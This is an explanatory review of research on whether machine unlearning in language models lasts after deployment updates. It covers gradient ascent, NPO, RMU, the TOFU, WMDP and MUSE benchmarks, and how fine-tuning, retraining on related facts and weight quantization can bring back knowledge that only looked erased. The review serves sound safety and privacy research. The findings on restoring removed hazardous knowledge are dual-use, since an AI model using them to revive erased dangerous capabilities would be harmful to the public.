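# Does unlearning last when a deployed model keeps learning?

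## What unlearning does, and how deployed weights keep changing

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a language model that can recite someone's details can still do so after the company deletes the original records. Authors have also sued over copyrighted text in training data, and some researchers see unlearning as a way to remove knowledge useful for building weapons from a model before release.

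Researchers usually test an unlearned model once, right after the unlearning, but many developers keep training their models after that. The model people use a month after release may have different weights from the one that passed the test, and knowledge that was gone during the test may have come back.

A model's weights are its adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. Together they determine the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The training program calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss, and the set of these rates of change is called the gradient. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the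 loss. Repeating these steps is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually for less time and on a smaller dataset.

Each step of gradient descent shifts many weights slightly, and each weight helps store many different facts. A developer therefore can't delete a person's information from a model the way one deletes a row from a database.

### The unlearning objective

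The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. The standard of success is the reference model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Replacing the old model with the reference model is the surest way to unlearn, and researchers call it exact unlearning. It is rarely practical for a large language model. As Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, full retraining costs too much at that scale, and outside auditors have no access to the private training data they would need.

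Nearly everything else is approximate unlearning, which starts from the trained model and fine-tunes it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the goal as eliminating the influence of the targets while preserving performance on everything else. The usual objective turns those two aims into two terms:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

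The forget loss is low when the model does badly, or differently, on the forget set. The retain loss is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The number λ sets the balance between them. The same sum appears in work as recent as *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026). In *BLUR* (2025) the training step that follows from it is written out:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of forget loss + λ × gradient of retain loss)

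where η is the step size. Unlearning of this kind is therefore itself a bout of fine-tuning. It differs from later fine-tuning only in its data and its loss, so there is no reason in principle why later fine-tuning could not push the weights back.

Most methods differ in their forget loss. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts them into targeted methods, which train the model to give a particular reply such as "I don't know", and untargeted methods, which don't specify what it should produce instead. It combines various forget losses with two kinds of retain term to form seven standard baselines. Three forget losses matter most for what follows.

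### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It tries to undo what the model learned from the forget set by updating the weights to raise the loss on that data, the reverse of ordinary training.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in a simple classifier that the push on the weights stays about as strong after the model has stopped predicting the forgotten answer. The weights therefore keep moving, and the distance they move grows in proportion to the number of steps. In their language-model experiments, gradient ascent on its own briefly brought the model closer to the reference model, then overshot. The model lost all general ability and produced gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse.

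Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their fix. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones: the forget-set answers. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Here p is the probability the model now gives the forgotten answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning began, and β is a setting. At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As p falls, W shrinks towards zero and the push weakens. With β at 1, an answer whose probability has dropped to a thousandth of p₀ gets about a five-hundredth of the gradient-ascent push. With β at 0.1, a value that some later experiments used, it still gets about two thirds. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the simple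 setting that Zhang and colleagues analysed mathematically, the weights' drift under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

They also found that the retain loss, which protects general ability, can improve forgetting. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer while the NPO term removes the particular facts.

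Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), trains a model's internal activations rather than its answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU picks one layer and a random direction, which stays fixed for the whole run. On forget-set text, it trains the activations at that layer to match a large vector pointing in the random direction, which makes them hard for later layers to use. On ordinary text, it penalises any departure from the original model's activations. Developers must choose the size of the large vector, and AdapRMU, a variant described in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), adjusts it to the size of the model's own activations.

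On Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, the unlearning method RMU cut accuracy on a four-option test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but scores dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the unlearned material.

None of the three forget losses measures whether the knowledge has left the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO use output probabilities, and RMU uses the activations of one layer. Unlearning could therefore result in removal, where the weights no longer hold the knowledge, or suppression, where the weights still store it but it no longer appears in outputs. The two can give identical scores at the time of testing. Li and colleagues tried to tell them apart by training a small classifier to predict the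 answers from the model's internal activations. The classifier did only slightly better than chance, but they still noted that RMU changes just three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence about lasting erasure comes from three test sets. They differ above all in whether a reference model is available.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made a reference model easy to obtain by inventing the data. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since no base model can have seen these authors before, fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining ones gives a reference model with little compute. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model with the reference model on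 the forget set, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably tell the two apart. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried unlearned effectively. Zhang and colleagues later reported that NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tested to pass 0.05 on the 20-author task while keeping most of the model's general ability. By late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. Its weakness is that facts from one short round of fine-tuning may be stored differently in the weights from facts a model has seen thousands of times in pretraining.

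WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is closer to the real worry. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry whose answers tend to go along with hazardous knowledge but are not the most dangerous part of it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 questions in the conference proceedings and 4,157 in another version. WMDP has no reference model, because retraining a large model without any of the relevant documents is expensive. Researchers instead compare scores with the 25% expected from guessing, which is an imperfect substitute. A model that had never seen a hazardous paper might still beat 25% by knowing general biology, so driving a score down to chance can mean erasing more than the model learned from the forget set.

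For MUSE, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text: BBC news articles from after August 2023, and the Harry Potter books, with fan-written encyclopedia pages about the books as the retain set. They scored each method on six points:

- whether the model still reproduces the text word for word
- whether it can answer questions about it
- whether an outsider can tell that the text was once in the training data
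- whether general ability survives
- whether the method copes with larger forget sets
- whether it copes with one deletion request after another

The third point shows that forgetting can go too far. An abnormally high loss on a passage reveals that someone tampered with the model, so Lee and colleagues compare the model with a retrained one and count both too little and too much forgetting as leakage. Only one of eight methods avoided severe leakage. The sixth point is the closest these benchmarks come to testing a changing model, but it covers only further deletions.

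### How weights change after release

A deployment update is any change to a model's weights after release. The main kinds differ in the data they use and how long the change lasts.

| Update | Data behind it | Is the change kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic fine-tuning | A chosen dataset: corrected answers, new instructions, a customer's own documents | Yes, in the new version or in the customer's separate copy |
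| Continued pretraining | Large quantities of new raw text, such as recent web pages | Yes |
| Online reinforcement learning | Users' reactions to the model's own outputs, converted into a reward | Yes, and the next round starts from it |
| Test-time training | The input the model is working on at that moment | Depends on the design: some systems restore the old weights after answering, others carry the change forward |

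In the first two, someone picks the data in advance and can at least search it for forgotten material. Online reinforcement learning offers less opportunity for that. It is a form of online fine-tuning, which repeatedly updates a deployed model on data from its own use. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely and doesn't need a set of correct answers to copy.

The best-documented case is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, it handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company collects users' reactions and updates the model in cycles of one and a half to two hours. That would make twelve to sixteen updates a day if the cycles ran around the clock. They report that the approach cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the share that users accept by 28%. They argue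 for doing more of this but concede that it is still the exception, and that most language-model companies train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. Both approaches change the weights, but they differ in how many updates occur between one unlearning test and the next.

Carrying out a deletion request also updates the deployed model. Under the GDPR a company has 30 days to act on a request, so it can't wait to process two requests together if they arrive 31 days apart. Carrying out such requests one after another on the same model is called continual unlearning. In *CATA* (2026), accuracy on categories erased by earlier requests partly returned after the model processed later ones. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar effect in image classifiers, which it calls spontaneous re-memorization.

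Work on unlearning has been slow to take these changes into account. *CURaTE* (2026), a paper on handling deletion requests in real time, mentions that fine-tuning after deployment may add to the training data, but assumes "for simplicity" that the data stays fixed. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) note in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* that even current methods with a mathematical guarantee do not account for a model that keeps learning.

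### The persistence gap

It is tempting to test an unlearned model again after an update and to call any rise in its score a failure. That would be wrong, because the update may have taught the model something that any model would have learned from it. The fair comparison is with the reference model. Take the unlearned model and the reference model, apply the same updates to both in the same order, and after each one measure both on questions about the forget set:

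gap after update k = accuracy of the unlearned model − accuracy of the reference model

Recovery occurs when the unlearned model regains more of the erased knowledge from an update than the reference model gains from the same update, so the gap between them becomes positive or grows. Persistence means that no recovery occurs over the whole sequence of updates.

Suppose the unlearned model and the reference model both score 26% on a four-option test. After a first update, both score 27%, so the unlearned model has recovered nothing. After a second, the unlearned model scores 41% and the reference model 28%, and this 13-point gap is the recovery. If both had scored 41% after the second update, the gap would have been zero and the unlearning would have lasted, even though the unlearned model's score would have risen just as much.

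The starting gap can also be negative, when unlearning has pushed a model below the reference. If a later update brings the model level with the reference, this does not count as recovery. The update has undone some excess damage, but the model contains no more knowledge than the reference model.

Testing has to follow each update, because removed knowledge can return and then disappear again. Training on something new often causes catastrophic forgetting, the unintended loss of earlier learning, which can erode returned knowledge as easily as any other. A single test at the end would miss the weeks when users could have accessed the returned knowledge.

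Online reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder because the unlearned model and the reference model give users different outputs and so collect different reactions to train on. Training one model on the other's log doesn't solve this because, as Behdin and colleagues explain, the method Cursor Tab uses needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions. The best available comparison is to run both models under the same procedure with similar users, which measures the effect of the whole process rather than of one batch of data.

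### Three ways knowledge can appear

Knowledge from the forget set can reappear after an update for at least two reasons. The first is that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, and the update disrupted the suppression. The second is that the new data contains the knowledge, so the model learns it again. For example, if a developer erases an author's biography and a month later trains the model on an encyclopedia with an entry on her, the model will learn about her again.

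In the third case, the model works out the answer from information it was meant to keep. It may have lost an author's nationality but still know that she won a prize open only to Norwegian citizens. Liu and colleagues count this among the hard problems in setting the scope of unlearning, since someone has to decide when one fact implies another. An update that improves a model's reasoning could make such answers more common without undoing any of the unlearning.

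Unlearning has failed only if a stored remnant resurfaces. The reference model has no remnant, but it gets the same encyclopedia and keeps the same facts about prizes, so relearning and inference should raise both models' scores by similar amounts and have little effect on the gap between them. A remnant can also make the unlearned model relearn faster than the reference model from the same entry, which would widen the gap.

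All three are unwelcome to someone trying to keep a dangerous ability out of a model, but they need different remedies. Better unlearning helps only against the remnant. Relearning calls for control over the update data, and inference calls for a wider forget set or limits on who may use the model. Without a reference model, it is also hard to know which of the three has happened. If a model's WMDP score rises from 31% to 45% after a round of fine-tuning, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned something new.

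## Why erased knowledge can still be in the weights

A model can regain erased knowledge by training on data that contains none of it. Writing out a single step of gradient descent shows when this happens.

Let F be the unlearned model's ordinary training loss on the forget set. (The forget loss in the unlearning objective runs the other way.) Let N be the loss on the new data that a developer uses after release. One training step moves the weights by

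change in weights = −η × gradient of N

where η is again the step size, or learning rate. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights, added up over all the weights. So for the forget set:

change in F ≈ −η × (gradient of F · gradient of N)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is positive, the gradients are aligned, and a training step that reduces error on the new data also reduces error on the forget set. The model then gets better at the erased material without seeing any of it. If the dot product is zero, the step leaves error on the forget set unchanged, and if it is negative, the step increases that error.

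The same formula applies to the reference model, which may also improve a little on the forget set when it trains on related data. Recovery therefore requires a larger dot product in the unlearned model than in the reference model. This tends to happen when the erased knowledge is still stored and the model relies on some of the same weights for that knowledge and for the new data.

### A toy example

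Consider an invented model in which every answer is a product of two numbers:

output = g × k

Each item the model has learned has its own stored value, k, and all items share one gate, g. The item to be erased has k = 5, and the gate starts at 1, so the output, k × g, is 5. Unlearning cuts the gate to 0.1 but leaves k at 5. The output falls to 0.5, and the knowledge would appear to be gone in a test of the model's answers.

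The developer then trains the model on another item, which has k = 2 and a target output of 2. This training changes only the gate. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for the gate is 2 × (2g − 2), which is −3.6 at g = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gate rises by 0.36.

| Training steps | Gate g | Output for the new item | Output for the erased item | Erased item in a model with k = 0 |
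|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 3.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 4.03 | 0 |

After three steps the erased item has regained most of its original value, although the developer never trained on it. The last column shows a model that never learned the item, so its stored value is 0 and opening the gate reveals nothing. The recovery is the difference between the last two columns.

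The gradient formula leads to the same conclusion. For the erased item, the gradient of F with respect to the gate is 5 × (5g − 5), which is −22.5 at the start. Multiplying by −3.6 gives a dot product of 81, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts that F will fall by 8.1. It actually falls by 6.48, because a step of 0.36 is too large for the approximation to be accurate. In the model with k = 0, the gradient of F with respect to the gate is zero, so the dot product is zero.

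The new data determines whether training raises or lowers the gate. If the second item's correct output were 0 instead of 2, one training step would lower the gate to 0.06 and the erased output to 0.3.

The toy leaves out the retain term. If the second item had been in the retain set, the retain term would have resisted closing the gate. But a retain term can itself produce aligned gradients. Suppose a developer runs gradient ascent with a retain loss R until the weights settle. They settle where the two terms push equally hard in opposite directions, which means that

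gradient of F = λ × gradient of R

At that point the two gradients are parallel. If the developer drops the forget term and continues training on the retain set, the first step must lower F, unless both gradients are zero. By contrast, in a reference model that has finished training on the retain set, the gradient of R is already close to zero, so further training on that set barely changes the model. This argument covers only the first step, and real unlearning runs often stop before the weights settle. But it predicts that training on the retain set alone could bring back erased knowledge.

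### Recovery in image classifiers

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) observed this in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of airplanes.

The 500 pictures to be forgotten were deliberately chosen to be unusual. A network that has never seen a typical airplane photograph will still label it correctly because it resembles other airplane photographs, so forgetting it makes no measurable difference. The network has to memorise an unusual picture. The reference model labelled just under half of the 500 pictures correctly.

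Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forget set down to about 50%, close to the reference model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each unlearned network for ten more passes through data that included the retain set but none of the forget set. For three of the methods, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%. One of these methods trains on random labels, another pushes the output probabilities away from the original model's, and the third, Circuit Breakers, changes internal activations, as RMU does. The reference model stayed at about 50% after the same extra training. The gap between the unlearned and reference models therefore grew from roughly zero to roughly 50 points, which is recovery in the strict sense.

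The result held when the 500 pictures came from all ten classes, with a larger network, and on two other image collections. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with test pictures the network had not trained on. This fits the balance argument, because unlearning had balanced the forget-set gradient against the gradient from the retain set in particular.

The experiment is clear evidence of suppression because the reference model was available for comparison and the extra data contained nothing to relearn. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, because the classifiers had memorised individual pictures, whereas a fact that a language model learns may appear in thousands of training documents.

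### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would explain why some methods resisted recovery better than others. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned models as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. The methods that failed worst had moved the weights the least, while more resistant methods, such as training on the retain set with a penalty on large weights, had moved them further.

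In the toy example, closing the gate changes one number by 0.9, while erasing the stored value changes k by 5. This suggests that if unlearning alters the outputs by making the smallest change to the weights, it will usually close the gate and leave the value stored. A small change also leaves most of the original weights in place, and a little later training can reverse it.

Moving a model's weights far from the original doesn't prove that the forgotten data is gone, however, because a developer could do this by changing weights unrelated to that data. Siddiqui and colleagues provide stronger evidence that distance matters. When they pushed the weights away from the original, the model better resisted relearning the forgotten data, though the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

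They also used a test called linear mode connectivity. It draws a straight line between two models by mixing their weights:

mixed weights = (1 − a) × original weights + a × unlearned weights

As a goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from the original model to the unlearned one. If every mixture along the way performs well, the two models are linearly connected. If performance collapses in between, a barrier separates them. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original model and the reference model, even though both had started training from the same initial weights. They found none between the original model and the unlearned models that recovered easily.

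Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so a barrier makes it harder for later training to return a model to its earlier state. A linear connection between two models also suggests that they work the same way inside. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) trained classifiers on pictures with an artificial cue, such as a coloured box, that was linked to the correct label, then fine-tuned them on pictures without it. Where the models before and after fine-tuning were linearly connected, they behaved identically on test pictures designed to reveal what they relied on, so fine-tuning had changed the weights but not the mechanism. By analogy, an unlearned model that is linearly connected to the original probably still processes the forgotten data in the same way.

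Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to recovery better than the size of the barrier did. One method that Siddiqui and colleagues tried created a larger barrier than the others but left the weights fairly close to the original, and it resisted recovery less well than the methods that moved the weights further. Barriers along a straight line may matter less because training can take another path, and the knowledge can come back without the weights returning to their original values.

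### The direction that fine-tuning takes

Distance measures how far unlearning moved a model's weights, but not whether later training moves them back. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses task vectors to study the direction of movement. A task vector is a model's weights after some training minus its weights before, so it shows which way that training moved them. The cosine of the angle between two task vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

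Wang and colleagues used NPO to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP from a language model. They compared how the weights changed during unlearning, during fine-tuning of the original model, and during fine-tuning of the unlearned model.

| Movements compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning the original, and fine-tuning the original | −0.92 | 157° |
| Fine-tuning the unlearned model, and the earlier unlearning | −0.41 | 114° |
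| Fine-tuning the unlearned model, and fine-tuning the original | 0.16 | 81° |

The −0.41 matters most for recovery because it means that fine-tuning the unlearned model partly reversed the unlearning. For every 100 units the weights moved during fine-tuning, they moved 41 units in the direction opposite to NPO's change. This figure describes the combined effect of many steps, while the dot-product formula describes only one.

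The cosine similarity of −0.92 is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues expected the two directions to oppose each other, reasoning that fine-tuning alone can't cause unlearning. But that reasoning shows only that the directions should not coincide, not that they should be nearly opposite. Two unrelated directions among billions of weights would normally be almost at right angles.

A cosine is also only a rough guide to how a model behaves. Wang and colleagues' method, which trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning, raised the cosine from −0.41 to 0.09, so fine-tuning no longer reversed the unlearning. But the method's cosine with the ordinary fine-tuning direction was 0.36, higher than NPO's 0.16. Wang and colleagues treat alignment with that direction as a sign of returning knowledge, yet their model kept its unlearning better than the NPO model did. The cosine counts all weights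 equally, although some affect a given piece of knowledge much more than others.

### Activations after unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked at activations instead of weights. They ran the same text through a language model before unlearning, after unlearning and after a further period of training, and compared the activations in every layer. They used four measures:

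- PCA similarity: whether the activations still vary mainly along the same direction. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions along which data varies most.
- PCA shift: how far the average activation has moved along the two main directions.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA): whether the texts that produced similar activations before still do so, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Fisher information: how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each weight.

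They also averaged the PCA shift over all layers into a single number, the mean PCA distance, which is zero for the original model.

After one deletion request, Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, did worse on the forget set, but its PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, so its internal processing had barely changed. Xu and colleagues explain this with a first-order approximation like the one above. A small change to weights near the output can sharply shift the probabilities of the final answer while leaving the earlier layers intact.

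The measures were most informative after 100 consecutive deletion requests, all carried out by gradient ascent. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%. Xu and colleagues varied only the learning rate, then trained the model briefly on the forget set again.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Mean PCA distance after retraining |
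|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

Accuracy after unlearning was similar in the second and third rows, but the mean PCA distance was more than ten times as large in the third, the only row in which the model failed to relearn. The distance therefore predicted, before any relearning was attempted, whether the unlearning could be reversed.

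The third row isn't a success either, because the unlearning had wrecked the model, whose accuracy on the retain set was 1.8% after retraining. Xu and colleagues call this irreversible, catastrophic forgetting. Their ideal is forgetting that is permanent and leaves everything else alone. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential weights. It cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8%, and training on part of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. The method also lowered retain-set accuracy from 65.5% to 55.9%. They describe the forgetting as "seemingly" irreversible, and in their main experiments retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore other unlearned models.

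Retraining on the forget set doesn't measure recovery, since a reference model would improve too. Xu and colleagues also tried other data on a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy had fallen to zero. Training on retain data, in the same quantity as the forget set, brought accuracy back to 75.9%, and unrelated data brought it to 65.7%. With a tenth as much of either, accuracy stayed near zero. Some of the rise may be a return of general ability, which the model had lost along with the erased material.

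The mean PCA distance also has no fixed threshold that separates suppression from removal. The Yi-6B model that recovered to 78.2% after retraining on the forget set had a distance of 31.7, but a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with a distance of 33.9 recovered to only 0.2%. The measure can rank different unlearning runs on one model, but a developer would have to recalibrate it for each model.

### A kernel account

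In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) offer a more detailed theory of why fine-tuning undoes earlier training. They focus mainly on safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but also apply the theory to unlearning.

They start with a score S, the probability that a model's answer has some desired property. For unlearning, the property is that the answer doesn't reveal the erased knowledge, so successful unlearning brings S close to 1. For answers that are a single token long, their result for one step of fine-tuning reduces to

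change in S ≈ η × S × (1 − S) × (A − B) · K · (p − π)

A is the model's probability distribution over tokens among answers that don't reveal the knowledge, and B is its distribution among answers that do. In the last bracket, p is the distribution of tokens in the new training data, and π is the model's current distribution for the same prompts. The kernel K is a table of dot products between gradients, which shows how much training on one prompt changes the model's response to another. This account splits up the dot product from the start of this section token by token.

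The last bracket contains two effects. Training raises the probability of whatever is in the new data, an effect Huang and colleagues call the driving force. Data on a topic close to the erased one may be linked through K more strongly to B than to A, in which case S falls even if the data contains none of the deleted text. Training also lowers the probability of whatever the model currently produces, which they call the rebound force. An unlearned model mostly produces answers that avoid the erased knowledge, so the rebound force works against the unlearning, and can do so even when the new data is unrelated to the topic.

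Recovery may start slowly because of the factor S × (1 − S). When S is 0.99 the factor is about 0.01, and when S is 0.5 it is 0.25, so the same pressure moves the score about 25 times as fast. A model that passes its test after the first few updates could therefore fail after more of them.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on safety and sentiment, not on unlearning. They trained several open models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the score was back near its starting point, and then repeated the original training. Models that had trained longer in the first round learned faster in the repeat, even though they started it with about the same scores. The first round had evidently left a change in the weights that the score didn't measure. If unlearning works the same way, two models with identical forget-set scores may differ greatly in how quickly they regain the knowledge.

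They also found that safety training on repetitive replies wore off faster than training on varied ones. By extension, unlearning should also wear off faster if a model is taught to answer every question about an erased topic with the same "I don't know", though they didn't test this.

The evidence for the theory is indirect because K is far too large to compute for a real language model. Huang and colleagues checked only that the models behaved as the formula predicts. The theory also assumes that the pattern of links in K stays roughly stable during training. This is plausible for a short round of fine-tuning but not for pretraining, so they limit the theory to knowledge learned in fine-tuning. That covers TOFU but excludes WMDP, which tests knowledge from pretraining.

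They also exclude RMU, because it changes activations rather than token probabilities. RMU is still reversible. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, it cut Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to 22.1%, and retraining brought the accuracy back to 78.5%. The simpler dot-product formula still covers such cases because it assumes nothing about how the model reached its current weights.

### Rounding the weights

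Erased knowledge can return even without any training. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, a process called quantization. A weight normally takes 16 bits, and at 4 bits it can have only 16 different values.

Suppose the allowed values near some weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The original weight was 0.32, and unlearning moved it to 0.34. Both round to 0.3. If the same happens to most weights, then the rounded version of the unlearned model is almost identical to the rounded version of the original, and the unlearning has disappeared. The change to this weight would have survived if unlearning had pushed it past 0.35.

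*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that models unlearned with methods that also protect general ability still held on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, they held 83%. The paper's explanation is that these methods change the weights very little, partly to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities.

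This is unusually direct evidence of suppression. Rounding adds no data, so the model can't have relearned anything, and a reference model has no hidden knowledge for rounding to uncover. This also matters in practice because developers may not realize that rounding a model after release is a deployment update.

Rounding doesn't always bring knowledge back, though. Xu and colleagues took a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy was 0% after 100 deletion requests and rounded its weights to 4 bits. Accuracy stayed at 0%, and the mean PCA distance hardly changed, from 31.7 to 32.2. Rewording the questions, adding text designed to get around restrictions and putting forget-set examples in the prompt didn't recover the knowledge either. But retraining on the forget set raised accuracy to 78.2%, almost the original figure. This is probably because the 100 rounds of unlearning had moved the weights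 too far for rounding to return them to their old values, but not too far for retraining to do so.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that rounding restored nothing in their image classifiers, even in those that recovered fully with retraining. They suggest that model size makes the difference. If unlearning moves a model a given total distance, the change in each weight gets smaller as the number of weights grows. For example, a distance of 10 is about 0.003 per weight in a network with 11 million weights and about 0.0001 in one with 7 billion. The smaller change is much more likely to vanish in rounding.

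If rounding an unlearned model's weights brings the knowledge back, the unlearning only suppressed it. The weights may still hold the knowledge even if rounding doesn't bring it back, as they did in the image classifiers.

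## Recovery from a few related examples

Retraining a neural network on part of what it has lost can bring back the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten 0s and 1s to another. After the network had learned them perfectly, they trained it on five new associations without rehearsing the old ones, which made it worse at the old ones. They then retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in this retraining, the network improved almost as much on the other 50 as on the retrained 50. The result held even when they retrained it on only ten. The strings were random, so the ten contained no information about the other 90.

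Hinton and Plaut explain that the knowledge of each association is distributed over many weights. Learning the new associations moved all those weights away from their old values. Retraining on a few of the old associations moved the weights back toward those values, which also helped recover the other old associations.

They illustrate this with a network that has two weights and one output. The weight settings that give the correct answer for association A form a line, and those for association B form another. The network gets both right only where the lines cross. Suppose later training moves the weights some distance from that point in a random direction, so they now lie on a circle around it. A small training step on A moves the weights straight towards line A. From most points on the circle, the same step also brings them closer to line B. If the lines cross at 60 degrees, this happens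 from two thirds of the circle. If they cross at right angles, the step runs parallel to line B and leaves the distance to it unchanged.

As with any later training, the size of the effect depends on how closely the gradients for A and B align. Unrelated gradients in a large network barely align, so A and B must have something in common for one to help the other. The inputs to Hinton and Plaut's network contained no negative numbers, so any two of them overlapped.

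The damage in their experiment was also random. Unlearning moves the weights in a direction chosen to worsen performance on the whole forget set at once, so retraining on a few erased facts may reverse that damage more easily than the experiment suggests.

### Training on some erased facts and testing on others

This experiment is harder to run on a language model, because the model can often infer one fact from another. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by choosing facts that are practically impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining data couldn't supply the answers, so any large gain had to come from knowledge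 still in the weights.

Their test follows from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the original model would have learned a different answer, but the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer to the question. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a retrained model can answer questions that its training data didn't cover, I must be above zero.

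Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. Three of their four datasets cover knowledge from pretraining: the years of events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlap. The fourth consists of invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They compared RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, and in their main results counted only runs that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. Their measure was

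recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Harsher unlearning didn't prevent this. On the years dataset, retraining brought back most of the forget set even after RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

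On the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A rate this low may mean that almost nothing returned, because the formula counts lucky guesses. A model that only guesses on a four-option test will score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 28% if the original model scored 90%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of retraining. That is close to guessing, so the facts were independent of each other.

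They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Their warning would apply to TOFU. But they had only one such dataset, and fine-tuned knowledge can also stay hidden in the weights. In another experiment, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

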